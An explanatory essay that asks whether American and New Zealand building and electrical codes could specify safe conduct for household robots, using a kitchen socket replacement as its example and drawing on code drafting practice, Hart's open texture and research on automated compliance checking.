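# Can Building and Electrical Codes Specify Safe Behaviour for Household Robots?

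## The written rules that govern a home, and the robots now entering it

Building and electrical codes set out how a house must be built and wired. No other safety rules that apply inside a home are as detailed. The American codes specify even the height of a stair and the distance between sockets along a wall. Several companies now want to put general-purpose robots in homes, where they would carry out spoken requests using arms and hands. Suppose a householder asks one to replace a worn kitchen socket that no longer grips a plug. This is a short, routine job for an electrician. Three kinds of written rule apply to it, and each governs something different.

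An *installation code* governs the finished work. The main American one for wiring, the National Electrical Code, requires the new socket to have internal shutters that stop a child from pushing a hairpin into one slot. It also requires a ground-fault circuit interrupter to protect the socket by cutting the power within a fraction of a second when current leaks to earth, for instance through a person. An inspector can test both long after the installer has left.

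A *work-practice standard* governs how a person carries out dangerous work. For electrical work in the United States, that standard is NFPA 70E, and most of what it would require here happens before anyone touches the socket. The worker finds every source of power, switches each one off and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. The worker then tests for voltage, checking the meter on a known live source before and after the test, because a broken meter can show no voltage on a live circuit.

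A *product safety standard* governs how a maker must design and test a machine before sale. One example is ISO 13482, an international standard for service robots, which covers matters such as whether the robot tips over, traps a hand or stops when it should. A robot could do well on all of these and still connect wires to the wrong terminals.

Most of the text in building and electrical codes describes the finished installation, such as the height of a riser, the slope of a pipe or the protection on a circuit, and contains little about how to carry out the work. An electrician who switches the circuit off first and one who works on live wires next to a wet sink can leave behind identical sockets, both of which comply. Some rules do govern acts, such as the National Electrical Code's requirement on how installers tighten terminals, but even that rule is meant to ensure a property of the finished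 joint.

The rules that do deal with conduct were written for employees. NFPA 70E is a workplace standard, and the federal regulations on safe electrical work bind employers. They cover an electrician whom a firm sends to the house, but not a householder who changes a socket or a robot that the householder owns, because neither is an employee.

Explicit knowledge is what people have put into words, numbers or drawings that others can read and use. Tacit knowledge is what people use when they act but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Building and electrical codes contain explicit knowledge. An electrician who pulls an old socket forward, feels the insulation crack and decides that the job is now bigger is relying at least partly on tacit knowledge.

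### How a code becomes law

Private bodies write most American codes. The National Fire Protection Association, a non-profit, publishes both the National Electrical Code and NFPA 70E. Anyone may propose a change to the electrical code. Panels of volunteers, including manufacturers, contractors, electricians, inspectors and insurers, then vote on the proposals, with a cap on how many seats any one interest can hold. A new edition appears every three years, and the latest is the 2026 edition. The International Code Council, whose voting members include local building officials, also revises its model code for houses, the International Residential Code, every three years.

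A model building or electrical code binds a householder only once a state, county or city adopts it, often with amendments. Adoption is also slow. California's current electrical code, which took effect in January 2026, is based on the 2023 national edition. In Missouri, cities and counties choose their own codes. Requirements for the same kitchen socket can therefore differ across a county line, and a robot's maker would need the address of the house to look up the rules.

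In England, by contrast, ministers make the Building Regulations, which are law but cover wiring only briefly. They require "reasonable provision" to protect people from fire and injury. The detail is in BS 7671, a national standard that is not law but that electricians normally follow to show they have complied.

### What household robots do in late 2026

The robots already common in homes are built for narrow tasks. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers make up a combined market of about $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that surveyed what robots could do task by task. A robot that could take on the socket job would be a different sort of machine, one that has barely arrived. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) still described humanoid robots for tidying the home as prototypes in November 2026. It also gives a projection of around 82,000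 humanoids shipped for all purposes in 2026, compared with some 2,500 in 2024.

The nearest thing to a household product is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. At launch, 1X said the first orders would ship to homes in 2026. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, treats the delivery dates as company plans, not as evidence that many households have one. 1X's order page, *NEO Home Robot*, offers early owners "basic autonomy" and, for chores the robot has not learned, scheduled remote supervision by a 1X employee. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, mentions unloading the dishwasher and watering plants, and adds that NEO still needs help. Epoch AI looked at a demonstration of NEO watering plants and thought the robot did not appear to be autonomous.

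Figure, a Californian robot maker, published a test in September 2026 that gives better evidence of what a robot can do alone. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its humanoids used a new AI model, Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A second model with the same task training, but without prior training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of trials.

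Another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, describes strict test conditions. To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit. Any safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but the company had trained the model on all three tasks elsewhere.

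Figure was testing its own product, but the test is much better evidence than a video because the company published its failures along with its successes. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. The 56% result doesn't measure how often the robot acted unsafely, because a trial that ended when someone had to step in for safety counts the same as one that ended with a toy under the sofa.

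Rachman and colleagues calculate that even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. Most of those mistakes are harmless if the robot is folding towels, but fewer mistakes are tolerable when it is working behind a kitchen socket.

None of these chores is electrical, plumbing or building work, and no company appears to sell a household robot for any of the three. Robots are also weak at the component skills. Changing a socket means working with stiff wires in a shallow box, loosening and tightening small screws, and folding everything back without straining a connection. The closest tasks in Epoch AI's survey are connecting the cables inside a computer case and assembling flat-pack furniture. No robot had attempted the whole cabling task. One system had plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each,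 but in the open, with room to work. For furniture, the best example was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. Epoch AI classed furniture assembly and cooking as "early research stage", and put folding laundry and tidying a bedroom in a higher class, "validated in lab".

Robot hands have improved since that survey. In July 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its new model could tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. This is an advance in dexterity, but tightening a terminal screw at the back of a wall box is still much harder than tying a knot on a table.

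Robots do handle electrical equipment outside the home. Electrical Contractor's *Robots at the breaker panel are tackling arc flash head on* describes a machine from Hardhat Robotics that flips circuit breakers on data-centre building sites, so that electricians don't have to stand in front of live equipment. The electrician directs it from a distance and remains in charge of the work. BOL News' *Robot electrician replaces humans in high-voltage repairs in China* reports that a robot has repaired a 10,000-volt power line. Epoch AI describes the bricklaying, demolition and surveying robots on building sites as specialised machines that each do one step. All of these robots work at sites where an employer, rather than a householder, is responsible for safety.

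The socket request is hypothetical for now, but perhaps not for long. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. Three years ago, he would have said they probably wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. The National Electrical Code is revised every three years, so his estimate allows for two or three more editions.

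### From an instruction to a movement

Figure, Google DeepMind and several others drive their robots with a *vision-language-action model*, an AI model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model until it outputs a suitable next motion for the joints, given the camera images and the instruction. The robot then runs the model repeatedly on new images, so that the hand corrects its course as the towel slips. Figure's first such model, *Helix*, has two parts. A slower part interprets the scene and the instruction and summarises them as numbers, and a faster part converts the summary into movement commands 200 times a second. Google DeepMind adds a separate planning model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how, in tasks lasting several minutes, this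 planner receives the request, works out the steps, sends them to the vision-language-action model to carry out, and tracks progress until the task is done.

For the socket, the planner might produce the step "switch off the kitchen circuit", and the other model would produce the path of the hand to the breaker. Neither requires a programmer to have written code about breakers. This limits where written rules can be introduced. An engineer can put the text of a rule into the planner's instructions, or choose training examples that comply with it. In a design like Helix, the part that moves the fingers receives only numbers, so it can't be given a rule as text.

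### Three questions about written rules

Whether codes can specify safe behaviour for such a machine is really three questions, and the answers may well differ.

Written rules largely specify what makes a finished socket safe, and they partly specify how to work on one safely. The sequence of switching off, locking and testing is written down quite exactly. It is less clear that anyone could write down in advance what to do when a toddler wanders in halfway through the work, or when the wires turn out to be forty years older than the kitchen.

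An inspector with a plug-in tester can check much of a socket in a minute, but can't tell from the test whether the power was off during the work. A robot may have an advantage over an electrician here, because it can record its camera images and movements. If someone could turn a rule about conduct into a test that a computer can run on that record, inspectors could check the robot's conduct as readily as they check the socket.

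Knowing the rules may not be enough to produce the behaviour. A robot might reach for the wrong breaker even if its model can reproduce the shut-off sequence perfectly. People have the same problem, which is why licensing boards for electricians commonly require years of supervised work as well as a written examination on the code.

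## What a code clause settles and what it leaves to judgement

Most clauses in the National Electrical Code state a condition and a requirement that applies when the condition is met. Many also have an exception or refer to other clauses. One clause that bears on the worn kitchen socket has all four parts. In the National Fire Protection Association's draft of the 2026 edition (NFPA, 2024), it applies when someone replaces a socket in a place where the code "elsewhere" requires ground-fault protection, and it requires the replacement to have that protection. To find out whether the condition is met, an installer has to turn to Section 210.8, which lists those places, including kitchens.

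The exception lets the installer fit a new socket of the old type, without ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) protection, if three conditions are met. First, the box in the wall is too small for a GFCI socket. Second, no box nearer the supply can take one either, since a GFCI socket there could also protect the sockets after it. Third, a GFCI circuit breaker in the main panel can't provide the protection.

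NFPA's *National Electrical Code Style Manual* (2023) reserves "shall" for mandatory rules and bars "must" as less clear. Permissive text uses "shall be permitted". An installer can ignore an option worded this way, but has to meet its conditions if they use it. "May" can appear in a rule only where a local authority has discretion. Explanations go into informational notes, which can't contain requirements, interpretations or recommendations.

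A non-binding note can refer to a binding rule. For example, one note under the clause on sockets with no earth wire refers to Section 250.114, which lists appliances that must have an earth connection, including refrigerators.

### Stating the measure or the result

A *prescriptive requirement* gives the exact measure, material or method, while a *performance requirement* gives the result and leaves the method open. The American electrical code is mostly prescriptive. New Zealand's Building Code, which has 35 technical clauses, is the best-known example of a performance-based code. *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking* (Dimyadi and Amor) explains that each clause specifies what a building must achieve, sometimes with a number and sometimes without.

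The New Zealand clause on falls requires a barrier wherever people could fall a metre or more, but it specifies the barrier's height only as "appropriate". A builder can settle the height in two ways. One is to follow the Acceptable Solution, a government document with fixed dimensions, which gives one metre for the edge of a deck on a house. A barrier built to those dimensions automatically complies. The other is an Alternative Solution, which Dimyadi and Amor describe as a proven engineering design, usually with calculations or simulations and an outside review. So a performance code still has plenty of numbers, but they are in an optional document, and someone has to exercise judgement only when a builder departs from them.

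The American ground-fault clause requires protection but leaves the choice of device open. *NEC Requirements for Receptacles*, from the American electrical trade magazine EC&M, lists the options as a GFCI breaker, a GFCI socket, or an ordinary socket wired after a GFCI socket.

### Clauses that a tape measure can settle

The rule on socket spacing, quoted in Code Book City's *National Electrical Code Articles and Information*, is very definite. No point along the floor line of a wall space may be more than 6 feet from a socket. Each socket therefore covers at most 12 feet of wall. The minimum number for an unbroken wall is its length in feet divided by 12, rounded up, so a 20-foot wall needs at least two.

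The rules on water are nearly as firm. NFPA's draft bars sockets within 3 feet horizontally of a bath or shower, up to 8 feet above the rim. If a bathroom is too small for that, an exception lets its one required socket go on the farthest wall, opposite the bath. In kitchens, protection used to depend on whether a socket served the countertop or how far it was from the sink. The Home Depot's *NEC 2023 Code Changes*, a retailer's guide, explains that the 2023 edition dropped both tests, so the requirement now covers kitchen sockets generally.

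Even these clauses depend on decisions about what to measure. The 6-foot rule applies to "wall space", which in the 2026 edition excludes every fixed cabinet, where it previously excluded only cabinets without a countertop, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (2025). The same wall can therefore need a different number of sockets under the two editions. Another 2026 clause bars sockets in certain positions within 24 inches of a countertop, and the department had to specify in its *2026 NEC FAQ* that the distance is measured from the countertop's nearest edge. These gaps are real but small, because two inspectors should get the same answer once the convention is fixed.

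### Terms that call for judgement

A *judgement term* is a phrase that people can apply only by weighing the particular case. The code's drafters try to keep such phrases out. NFPA's *NEC Style Manual* (2020) lists 54 "possibly unenforceable and vague terms", including "adequate", "reasonable", "suitable" and "safe". Panels must review each use in context and remove the term if it makes the requirement vague. The manual gives the example of a rule on conduit, the pipe that carries wires, which should read "supported at intervals not exceeding 3 m" rather than "adequately supported at periodic intervals".

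The workmanship clause shows how hard this can be. The rule dates from 1897 and for most of its history required a "neat and workmanlike" job, and both adjectives are on the list. The 2023 edition replaced them with "professional and skillful manner", mainly to remove vagueness, according to EC&M's *NEC Definition of “Professional and Skillful Manner”* (2023). This probably didn't work. EC&M's *How to Meet NEC 110.12* (2025) points out that the code doesn't define the new phrase either. A note refers readers to a separate standard on good workmanship, but a note can't make that standard binding.

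Johnston (2026), in *Workmanship in Electrical Construction*, thinks the clause is now less clear. Johnston, who used to chair the committee that coordinates the code's panels, argues that people in the trade generally understood the old wording. The revision also replaced a description of the work, which an inspector can look at ("neat and workmanlike"), with a description of the installer ("professional and skillful"). This moves the rule towards conduct, but the clause does not specify what that conduct should be.

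"Readily accessible" is a clearer term. A GFCI has to be in a readily accessible location so that people can reach its test and reset buttons. "Readily" is on the list of suspect words, but the code defines the whole phrase. A person must be able to reach the device quickly, without tools other than keys, and without climbing, moving obstacles or fetching a ladder. This definition settles most cases, but it leaves some doubt about whether a refrigerator on castors counts as an obstacle when the GFCI socket is behind it.

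NFPA's 2023 manual defines "practicable" as "feasible", a word on the 2020 list of vague terms. EC&M's *Does the NEC require GFCI protection when replacing a non-GFCI receptacle* explains that the earlier exception to the ground-fault clause applied where replacement was "impracticable", for example because the box was too small for a GFCI socket. In the 2026 wording, the drafters replaced "impracticable" with the three conditions about boxes and breakers. The panel said it aimed to make installers exhaust every means of protection before using the exception.

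In other places a person decides, so nobody can tell from the code's text alone what a particular inspector will accept. "Approved" equipment is equipment acceptable to the "authority having jurisdiction", which for a house usually means the local building department and its inspector. The style manual's example of acceptable "may" wording lets that authority waive specific requirements or allow other methods.

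The code also defines a *qualified person* as someone who has skills and knowledge related to the equipment and has received training in recognising and avoiding its hazards. The definition doesn't specify hours of training or require a test. Johnston thinks it should also require experience. Some clauses require a qualified person, including one on low-voltage power systems in suspended ceilings. No general rule requires one for every installation, though Johnston thinks the code is moving that way. The code therefore doesn't settle who may change a kitchen socket, though state licensing law, which is separate, may. The definition also assumes that the person is human, and it is unclear what "has received safety training" would mean for a robot whose model has learned from training manuals.

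### Replacing the socket in an old kitchen

Suppose the house dates from the 1950s and is in a place that has adopted the 2026 edition. The worn socket has two slots, and the householder would like one that takes a three-pin plug. The installer first checks whether the box contains an earth wire. Mike Holt Enterprises' *Understanding 2026 NEC Requirements for Bonding and Grounding* (2026) explains that if it does, the new socket must have an earth terminal and the installer must connect the wire to it. In this kitchen the box contains two wires and no earth, so the code allows three replacements.

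| Replacement | Label required | Position in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Another two-slot socket | None | Needs GFCI protection from elsewhere on the circuit, unless the three-part exception applies |
| A GFCI socket | "No Equipment Ground" | Complies with the ground-fault rule by itself |
| An ordinary three-pin socket supplied through a GFCI | "GFCI Protected" and "No Equipment Ground" | Complies with the ground-fault rule |

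A three-pin socket with nothing connected to its earth pin can be acceptable if a GFCI protects it. The GFCI compares the current that flows out along one wire with the current that returns along the other, and cuts the power when they differ by a few thousandths of an ampere. Mike Holt Enterprises notes that the earth wire plays no part in this.

But a GFCI protects people differently than an earth wire does. Suppose a live wire inside a toaster comes loose and touches the metal case. With an earth wire, a large current flows at once and trips the breaker, usually before anyone touches the toaster. Without one, the case can stay live until someone touches it. The GFCI then cuts the power, but the person still gets a very short shock.

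This is why the code forbids the installer from linking the earth terminals of these sockets to one another. A link would connect the metal cases of several appliances, so a fault in the toaster could make the kettle live as well.

Running a new earth wire to the box is a better solution, which the code permits but doesn't require for a replacement. The choice may depend on what the householder plugs in. If the socket feeds the refrigerator, Section 250.114 requires an earth connection, which none of the three replacements provides. An installer who read only the replacement clause would miss this requirement.

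Many of the remaining decisions have fixed answers. A three-pin replacement must have the child-resistant shutters that the code has required in homes since 2008, but two-slot replacements are exempt. Kitchens, including their replacement sockets, also need arc-fault protection, which cuts the power when it detects signs of sparking in a damaged wire or loose joint. Aluminium wires can be connected directly only to a device marked for them. The push-in connections on the back of many sockets are only for solid copper wire of one size, on circuits of no more than 15 amperes. This rules them out on the 20-ampere counter circuits that the code now requires in kitchens, although an old kitchen may have a smaller circuit. The cover plate must hide the opening completely and sit against the wall.

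Suppose a brittle cable's insulation cracks as the old socket comes forward. According to the Minnesota summary, new text in the 2026 edition requires installers to replace wiring that is no longer "suitable for use" because of damage from causes such as overheating, water or corrosion. EC&M's *2026 NEC Changes* interprets this as ruling out tape and patches, but adds that an inspector still has to decide whether the wiring is truly damaged. The code therefore specifies what to do about a damaged cable, but someone has to judge whether this one is damaged and how far into the wall to look. A wrong judgement either leaves a fire risk behind the plaster or means tearing out a kitchen wall unnecessarily.

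The code does not cover some decisions at all. A toddler may come in while the box is open. The shutters required by the code protect that child for the life of the socket, but the code has no rule for the half hour before the cover plate goes on. A resident may keep insulin in a refrigerator on the same circuit. The code has no rule about asking before switching off the power, or about how long it can stay off.

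The code's drafters could leave out the toddler because they expected a sensible adult to do the work, so it would be unfair to call these omissions drafting errors. Mike Holt Enterprises' *Introduction to the National Electrical Code* explains that the code's opening article says it is not intended as an instruction manual. Electrical Contractor's *Standing the Test of Time* describes the code as one part of a system that also includes product standards and enforcement, and that relies on trained people.

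### Hart's doubtful fringe

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why rules leave some cases undecided. He argued that any general rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe where its application is open to doubt, a feature he called *open texture*. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the question.

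Rules leave some cases doubtful for two reasons. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts. And because they haven't foreseen the toy car, they haven't decided how much they value a quiet park against a child's fun. Whoever decides the doubtful case has to make that choice, and so does a little of the rule-maker's work.

Later writers defended vague words as a tool that drafters choose. Timothy Endicott argues that precision can be arbitrary. A law that set an exact minimum age for leaving a child alone would condemn some harmless cases and allow some dangerous ones. Jeremy Waldron argues that a standard such as "reasonable speed" guides drivers by making them think about the road in front of them. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argues that precise rules take more effort to write than vague ones but less to apply, so precision is most worthwhile where the same situation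 comes up often.

Hart had already accepted part of this in the same book, which discusses standards such as "due care" that lawmakers use when cases vary too much for a rule to settle them in advance. The remaining disagreement is over how many of the vague words in a real code are deliberate.

Hart's account fits the kitchen clauses well. The drafters of the 2023 edition removed one source of borderline cases when they dropped the question of whether a socket "serves" the countertop. But the rule still depends on the word "kitchen", and in an open-plan house somebody has to decide where the kitchen ends. The refrigerator on castors is another borderline case of the kind Hart describes. The rule is still useful despite these doubts, because most kitchens have walls and most GFCI sockets aren't behind refrigerators.

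There is also good evidence that drafters keep some vague words deliberately. When a panel revised the 2026 rule on what can share a heating system's circuit, it chose "similar", which is on the list of suspect terms, as a catch-all to avoid excluding equipment it hadn't thought of, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *National Electrical Code 2026 Changes to Chapter Four* (2026). In an earlier cycle, Holland, in *1-105 Log #384 NEC-P01 Final Action*, proposed deleting "likely" from the rule on working space around electrical panels because the style manual lists it as unenforceable, but the panel rejected the proposal. "Suitable for use", in the new text on damaged wiring, looks like the same kind of choice, since it would be very hard to set a numerical limit for every way a cable can age.

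But this defence doesn't cover everything. For the same 2026 edition, the panel responsible for sockets replaced "similar" in a clause on porches and canopies with "other water shedding structures". It also deleted a ban on "unnecessary" wire joints in light fittings because nobody could enforce it. The workmanship clause looks more like an unsolved problem than a deliberate grant of discretion, and Johnston calls it a work in progress after more than 120 years.

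Kaplow's point about cost explains the pattern better than a general preference for or against vagueness. Electricians space sockets along walls and choose GFCIs every day, so it is worth a panel's time to settle those questions once. Old cables go wrong in too many ways for a panel to list. If this explanation is right, lists will replace some judgement terms as experience builds up, as happened with "impracticable", while other terms will stay.

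The refrigerator with the insulin in it poses a different problem, because the rule is clear but following it could cause harm. The ground-fault rule applies to a kitchen refrigerator's socket, and a GFCI that trips while the resident is away could spoil the medicine. Mars Electric's *210.8 Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupter Protection for Personnel*, a contractor's copy of the clause, includes an exception for a socket that supplies only a permanently installed security system, but none for a refrigerator. Another part of the code does allow for the danger of losing power. It drops the requirement for overload protection on motors where a power loss would cause a hazard, such as those on fire pumps. An installer can therefore comply with every clause and still leave the resident worse off. Suggesting a battery-powered temperature alarm would deal with much of the risk, but someone first has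 to ask what is in the refrigerator.

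## How much of a building code a computer can apply

Engineers have been trying to automate the checking of building designs since the 1960s, when researchers rewrote American steel specifications as tables of conditions and actions. Results from this field, called *automated compliance checking*, are the nearest thing to a measurement of how much of a code is explicit. A program can apply only what somebody has spelled out, so the clauses it can't apply show roughly where human readers add something that isn't in the text. The measurement is rough because a program also fails when it lacks data about the building, and the studies don't always separate the two causes. The studies deal mostly with designs for new buildings, and none of those discussed below covers the National Electrical Code.

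A *computable rule* is one that lets a computer determine from data whether a building complies. The data usually come from a *building information model*, a digital model in which each wall, door and pipe is an object with recorded properties such as thickness or material.

### Turning a sentence into a test

Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues (2020), in *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for Automated Compliance Audit*, describe how to turn a building code into rules a computer can apply. Software extracts the text of a code document, splits long paragraphs into sentences and gives each rule an identifier that links it to its source. An expert then fills in a form for each sentence, separating the conditions from the conclusion and marking the rule as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. The form also lists the things, properties and relationships in the sentence, using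 terms from a shared dictionary. A colleague reviews the form, then a program checks it for undefined terms and faulty logic and encodes the rule in LegalRuleML, an open standard for legal rules. Checking software can then test a building model against the encoded rule and report the result.

A clause on basement walls is simple enough to convert in full. The 2009 edition of the International Building Code, an American model code for larger buildings, requires exterior basement walls and foundation walls to be at least 7½ inches thick. Zhang and El-Gohary (2015), in *Automated Information Transformation for Automated Regulatory Compliance Checking in Construction*, write the part about basement walls in Prolog, a programming language for logic:

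```
compliant(T) :- thickness(T),
                exterior_basement_wall(W),
                has(W, T),
                greater_than_or_equal(T, quantity(7½, inches)).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". A thickness T therefore complies if it belongs to some exterior basement wall W and is at least 7½ inches. Foundation walls need a second rule, identical except for the type of wall. Together, the two rules express everything in the sentence.

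Suppose the building model lists three basement walls. The first is 8 inches thick, so all four conditions hold and the program returns "compliant". The second is 7 inches thick, so the last condition fails and the program returns nothing. The third has no recorded thickness, so the program returns nothing again. A checker that treats every missing result as a failure would reject the third wall because somebody left a field blank. *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings* (Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls for checkers to have a third answer, "unknown".

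The same study quotes a clause that is hard to convert. English hospital guidance says that a touchdown base, a small work counter for staff, should be "recessed sufficiently" from circulation routes that someone standing or perching on a stool there doesn't cause an obstruction. The counter, the route and the distance between them are easy to express in logic. But the clause gives no minimum distance, so a programmer would have to work one out from the size of a human body. Once an expert has chosen a number, the check is as easy as the one for the basement wall, but another expert might choose a different number.

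Clauses that give numbers can also be hard for a computer to apply. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that a parking bay must be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. A program could read the width the designer recorded, read that width but use the drawn shape if there is no record, measure the bay's flat outline, or find the smallest rectangle that encloses it. The first two methods fail if the record is out of date. The outline method fails if the designer drew only the painted lines, and the rectangle method fails if the bay is skewed. All four fail if a column sticks out into the bay.

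More precise wording would help the programmer, but Anand and colleagues point out that the geometrical terms it requires would mean little to many building experts. The people who know what the rule is for then could not tell whether the program applies it properly.

### The New Zealand count

Dimyadi and colleagues applied their procedure to 22 of the documents that support New Zealand's Building Code. Twenty were Acceptable Solutions, the optional documents that give fixed dimensions. The other two were Verification Methods, which contain calculations and tests that a designer can use to show compliance. Six experts, with backgrounds ranging from fire engineering to computational logic, encoded 10,729 rules in six months. These represent about 80% of the text that states requirements in the 22 documents.

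The team then tried some of the rules in a prototype checker with one building model, and only about half worked without further human input. Multiplying the two figures (0.8 × 0.5) implies that a computer could apply about 40% of the text unaided.

The calculation assumes that the rules in the trial were typical of all 10,729 and that rules are spread fairly evenly over the text. Even then, 40% overstates how much of New Zealand's building code is explicit, because the team chose the most prescriptive documents available and left out the code's own performance clauses, such as the one that requires a barrier of "appropriate" height.

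However, 40% understates how explicit these 22 documents are. Rules needed human help mainly because the building model lacked detail. A rule about the slope of a drain is explicit even if the architect never recorded the slope, and with a fuller model the figure could rise towards 80%. So 80% is the better estimate of how much of this text people can spell out, while 40% is an estimate of how much a computer could use in one trial. Both figures count a rule about a label the same as a rule that prevents a fire. All four authors had positions at Compliance Audit Systems, a company in this field, so they had some interest in a high number, though they were open about the half that didn't work.

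They describe what went wrong with the remaining text but don't break it down by cause. Some clauses use terms that require judgement, such as "where practicable". Others put requirements in drawings, which were often hard to turn into rules, though most tables could be converted semi-automatically. Calculations about space and time often needed outside software. The word "under" also caused difficulty because it describes a different relationship when a beam is under another beam than when a drain is under a building.

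The encoding also exposed faults in the documents. Some documents cited outdated standards. In a few places, an Acceptable Solution for one clause of the code contradicted the Acceptable Solution for another. More exact logic can't resolve these contradictions, because someone has to decide which document takes precedence.

The most telling result is probably that several experts translated the same document differently. The team had to choose preferred versions as templates. Some of this variation was surely a matter of notation, but the team attributed it partly to the subjectivity of interpreting ordinary language, which suggests that each reader added something the document didn't state.

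### Why other studies report different shares

Zhang and El-Gohary report much higher figures for their software, which converts sentences into logic automatically. They tested it on the concrete chapter of the 2009 International Building Code. Of the logic the software produced, 98.2% was correct (precision), and it produced 99.1% of the logic required (recall).

The test covered only the chapter's 62 sentences with quantitative requirements, which compare a property with a number. In the three chapters that the researchers used for development and testing, quantitative requirements made up 41% of the total on average. The software therefore did very well on the most explicit part of the code.

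The percentages are also based on small pieces of logic, not whole rules. The 62 sentences needed 1,901 pieces, about 31 each, and the reported figures imply that roughly 35 of the pieces produced were wrong. One wrong piece can make a whole rule wrong, and depending on how the errors were distributed, anywhere from a handful of the 62 rules to more than half could have contained one.

*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later and more complete system by Zhang and El-Gohary caught 98.7% of violations on the same chapter, but that about one in eight of its alarms was false.

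This choice of easy material is common. *CODE-ACCORD* (2024), which presents a collection of annotated sentences from building regulations, reports finding no earlier work on automating such regulations that dealt with subjective requirements, and includes them for that reason.

In *Experiences on Converting Interpretative Regulations into Computable Rules*, Hjelseth (2012) examined the whole of ISO 21542, an international standard on making buildings accessible to disabled people, and sorted 680 statements from it into three categories. A programmer could "transcribe" 383 of them (about 56%) directly into rules. Another 178 (26%) were candidates to "transform", because an expert might find a measurable substitute for a vague phrase. The remaining 119 (17%) were to "transfer" to a professional for interpretation. Binding statements were more explicit than advice, and 66% of the "shall" statements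 could go straight into rules, compared with 44% of the "should" statements.

How much of this standard counts as computable depends on the statements that have to be transformed. For parking spaces that should be "as close as possible" to an entrance, Hjelseth proposes a maximum distance in millimetres, but Hjelseth's table gives it only as "x", so somebody still has to choose the distance. For windows that should be easy to open, Hjelseth proposes a list of approved types.

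Replacing a rule's wording with a measurable limit can also change what the rule requires. With a fixed maximum distance, a designer could comply while leaving a much closer space unused. The standard also requires a powered door to stay open for "sufficient time" for safe passage, which Hjelseth's table lists as a maximum time. This looks like a mistake, since people who walk slowly need the door to stay open for a minimum time.

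Solihin and Eastman (2015), in *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development*, classified rules by how much a computer has to do. As Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues summarise the scheme, it has four classes:

| Class | What the checker needs | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or a few recorded facts | Whether a socket has child-resistant shutters |
| 2 | A value that it can easily derive from recorded facts | The distance from a socket to a bath |
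| 3 | An extended data structure | A map of all the routes out of a building |
| 4 | Proof that a proposed solution works | A fire simulation for an unusual design |

These classes don't correspond to how explicit a rule is. A limit on the length of an escape route can be fully explicit and still take a lot of computing, while the touchdown base needs hardly any once someone has supplied a number. Solihin and Eastman thought that whether a computer can apply a performance requirement depends on whether the applicant's evidence is acceptable. They also warned, in *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* (2016), that rules are often much more complex than their wording suggests, because interpreting them fully takes expert knowledge.

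Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues analysed six English documents that apply to healthcare buildings, including the Building Act, hospital guidance and a sustainability scheme. They listed 18 capabilities that a good format for computable rules should have, such as expressing exceptions, cross-references and a ranking of documents in case two conflict. They didn't calculate how much of the documents was computable.

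They also argue that researchers give up on rules too early. For example, Solihin and Eastman had found it difficult to handle a requirement that all patient rooms be visible from "the nurse station". The word "the" implies that each room already has its own station, so the checker has much less to work out. If this is common, programs have failed on some explicit clauses because programmers misread them.

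*Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking*, however, reports that existing systems leave 53% of building requirements to manual checking, mainly because of ambiguity. Its analysis of English hospital guidance found that regulators intended some of the ambiguity, just as the drafters of the American electrical code intended the word "similar" to be ambiguous.

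These numbers count different things in different documents, so averaging them would be a mistake, but they fit a rough pattern. A computer can use about half of a typical mixed document nearly as written, and people can turn perhaps four-fifths of the most prescriptive documents into explicit rules. Much of the rest could become computable, but only if someone with the authority to do so settles what the drafters left open.

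### What language models have changed

The New Zealand team encoded about 300 rules per person per month, and code bodies keep revising the text. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) still names the automatic conversion of rules into machine-readable form as the main bottleneck. Researchers now use language models for this, with modest early results. Shi and colleagues report that in *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored about 70% on a measure that combines precision and recall when it translated building regulations into LegalRuleML.

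By 2025, language models were also writing checking programs. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025), a model reads the building code and writes scripts to check compliance, which the design program Revit then runs with some human help. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) connects a language model to existing rule-checking software.

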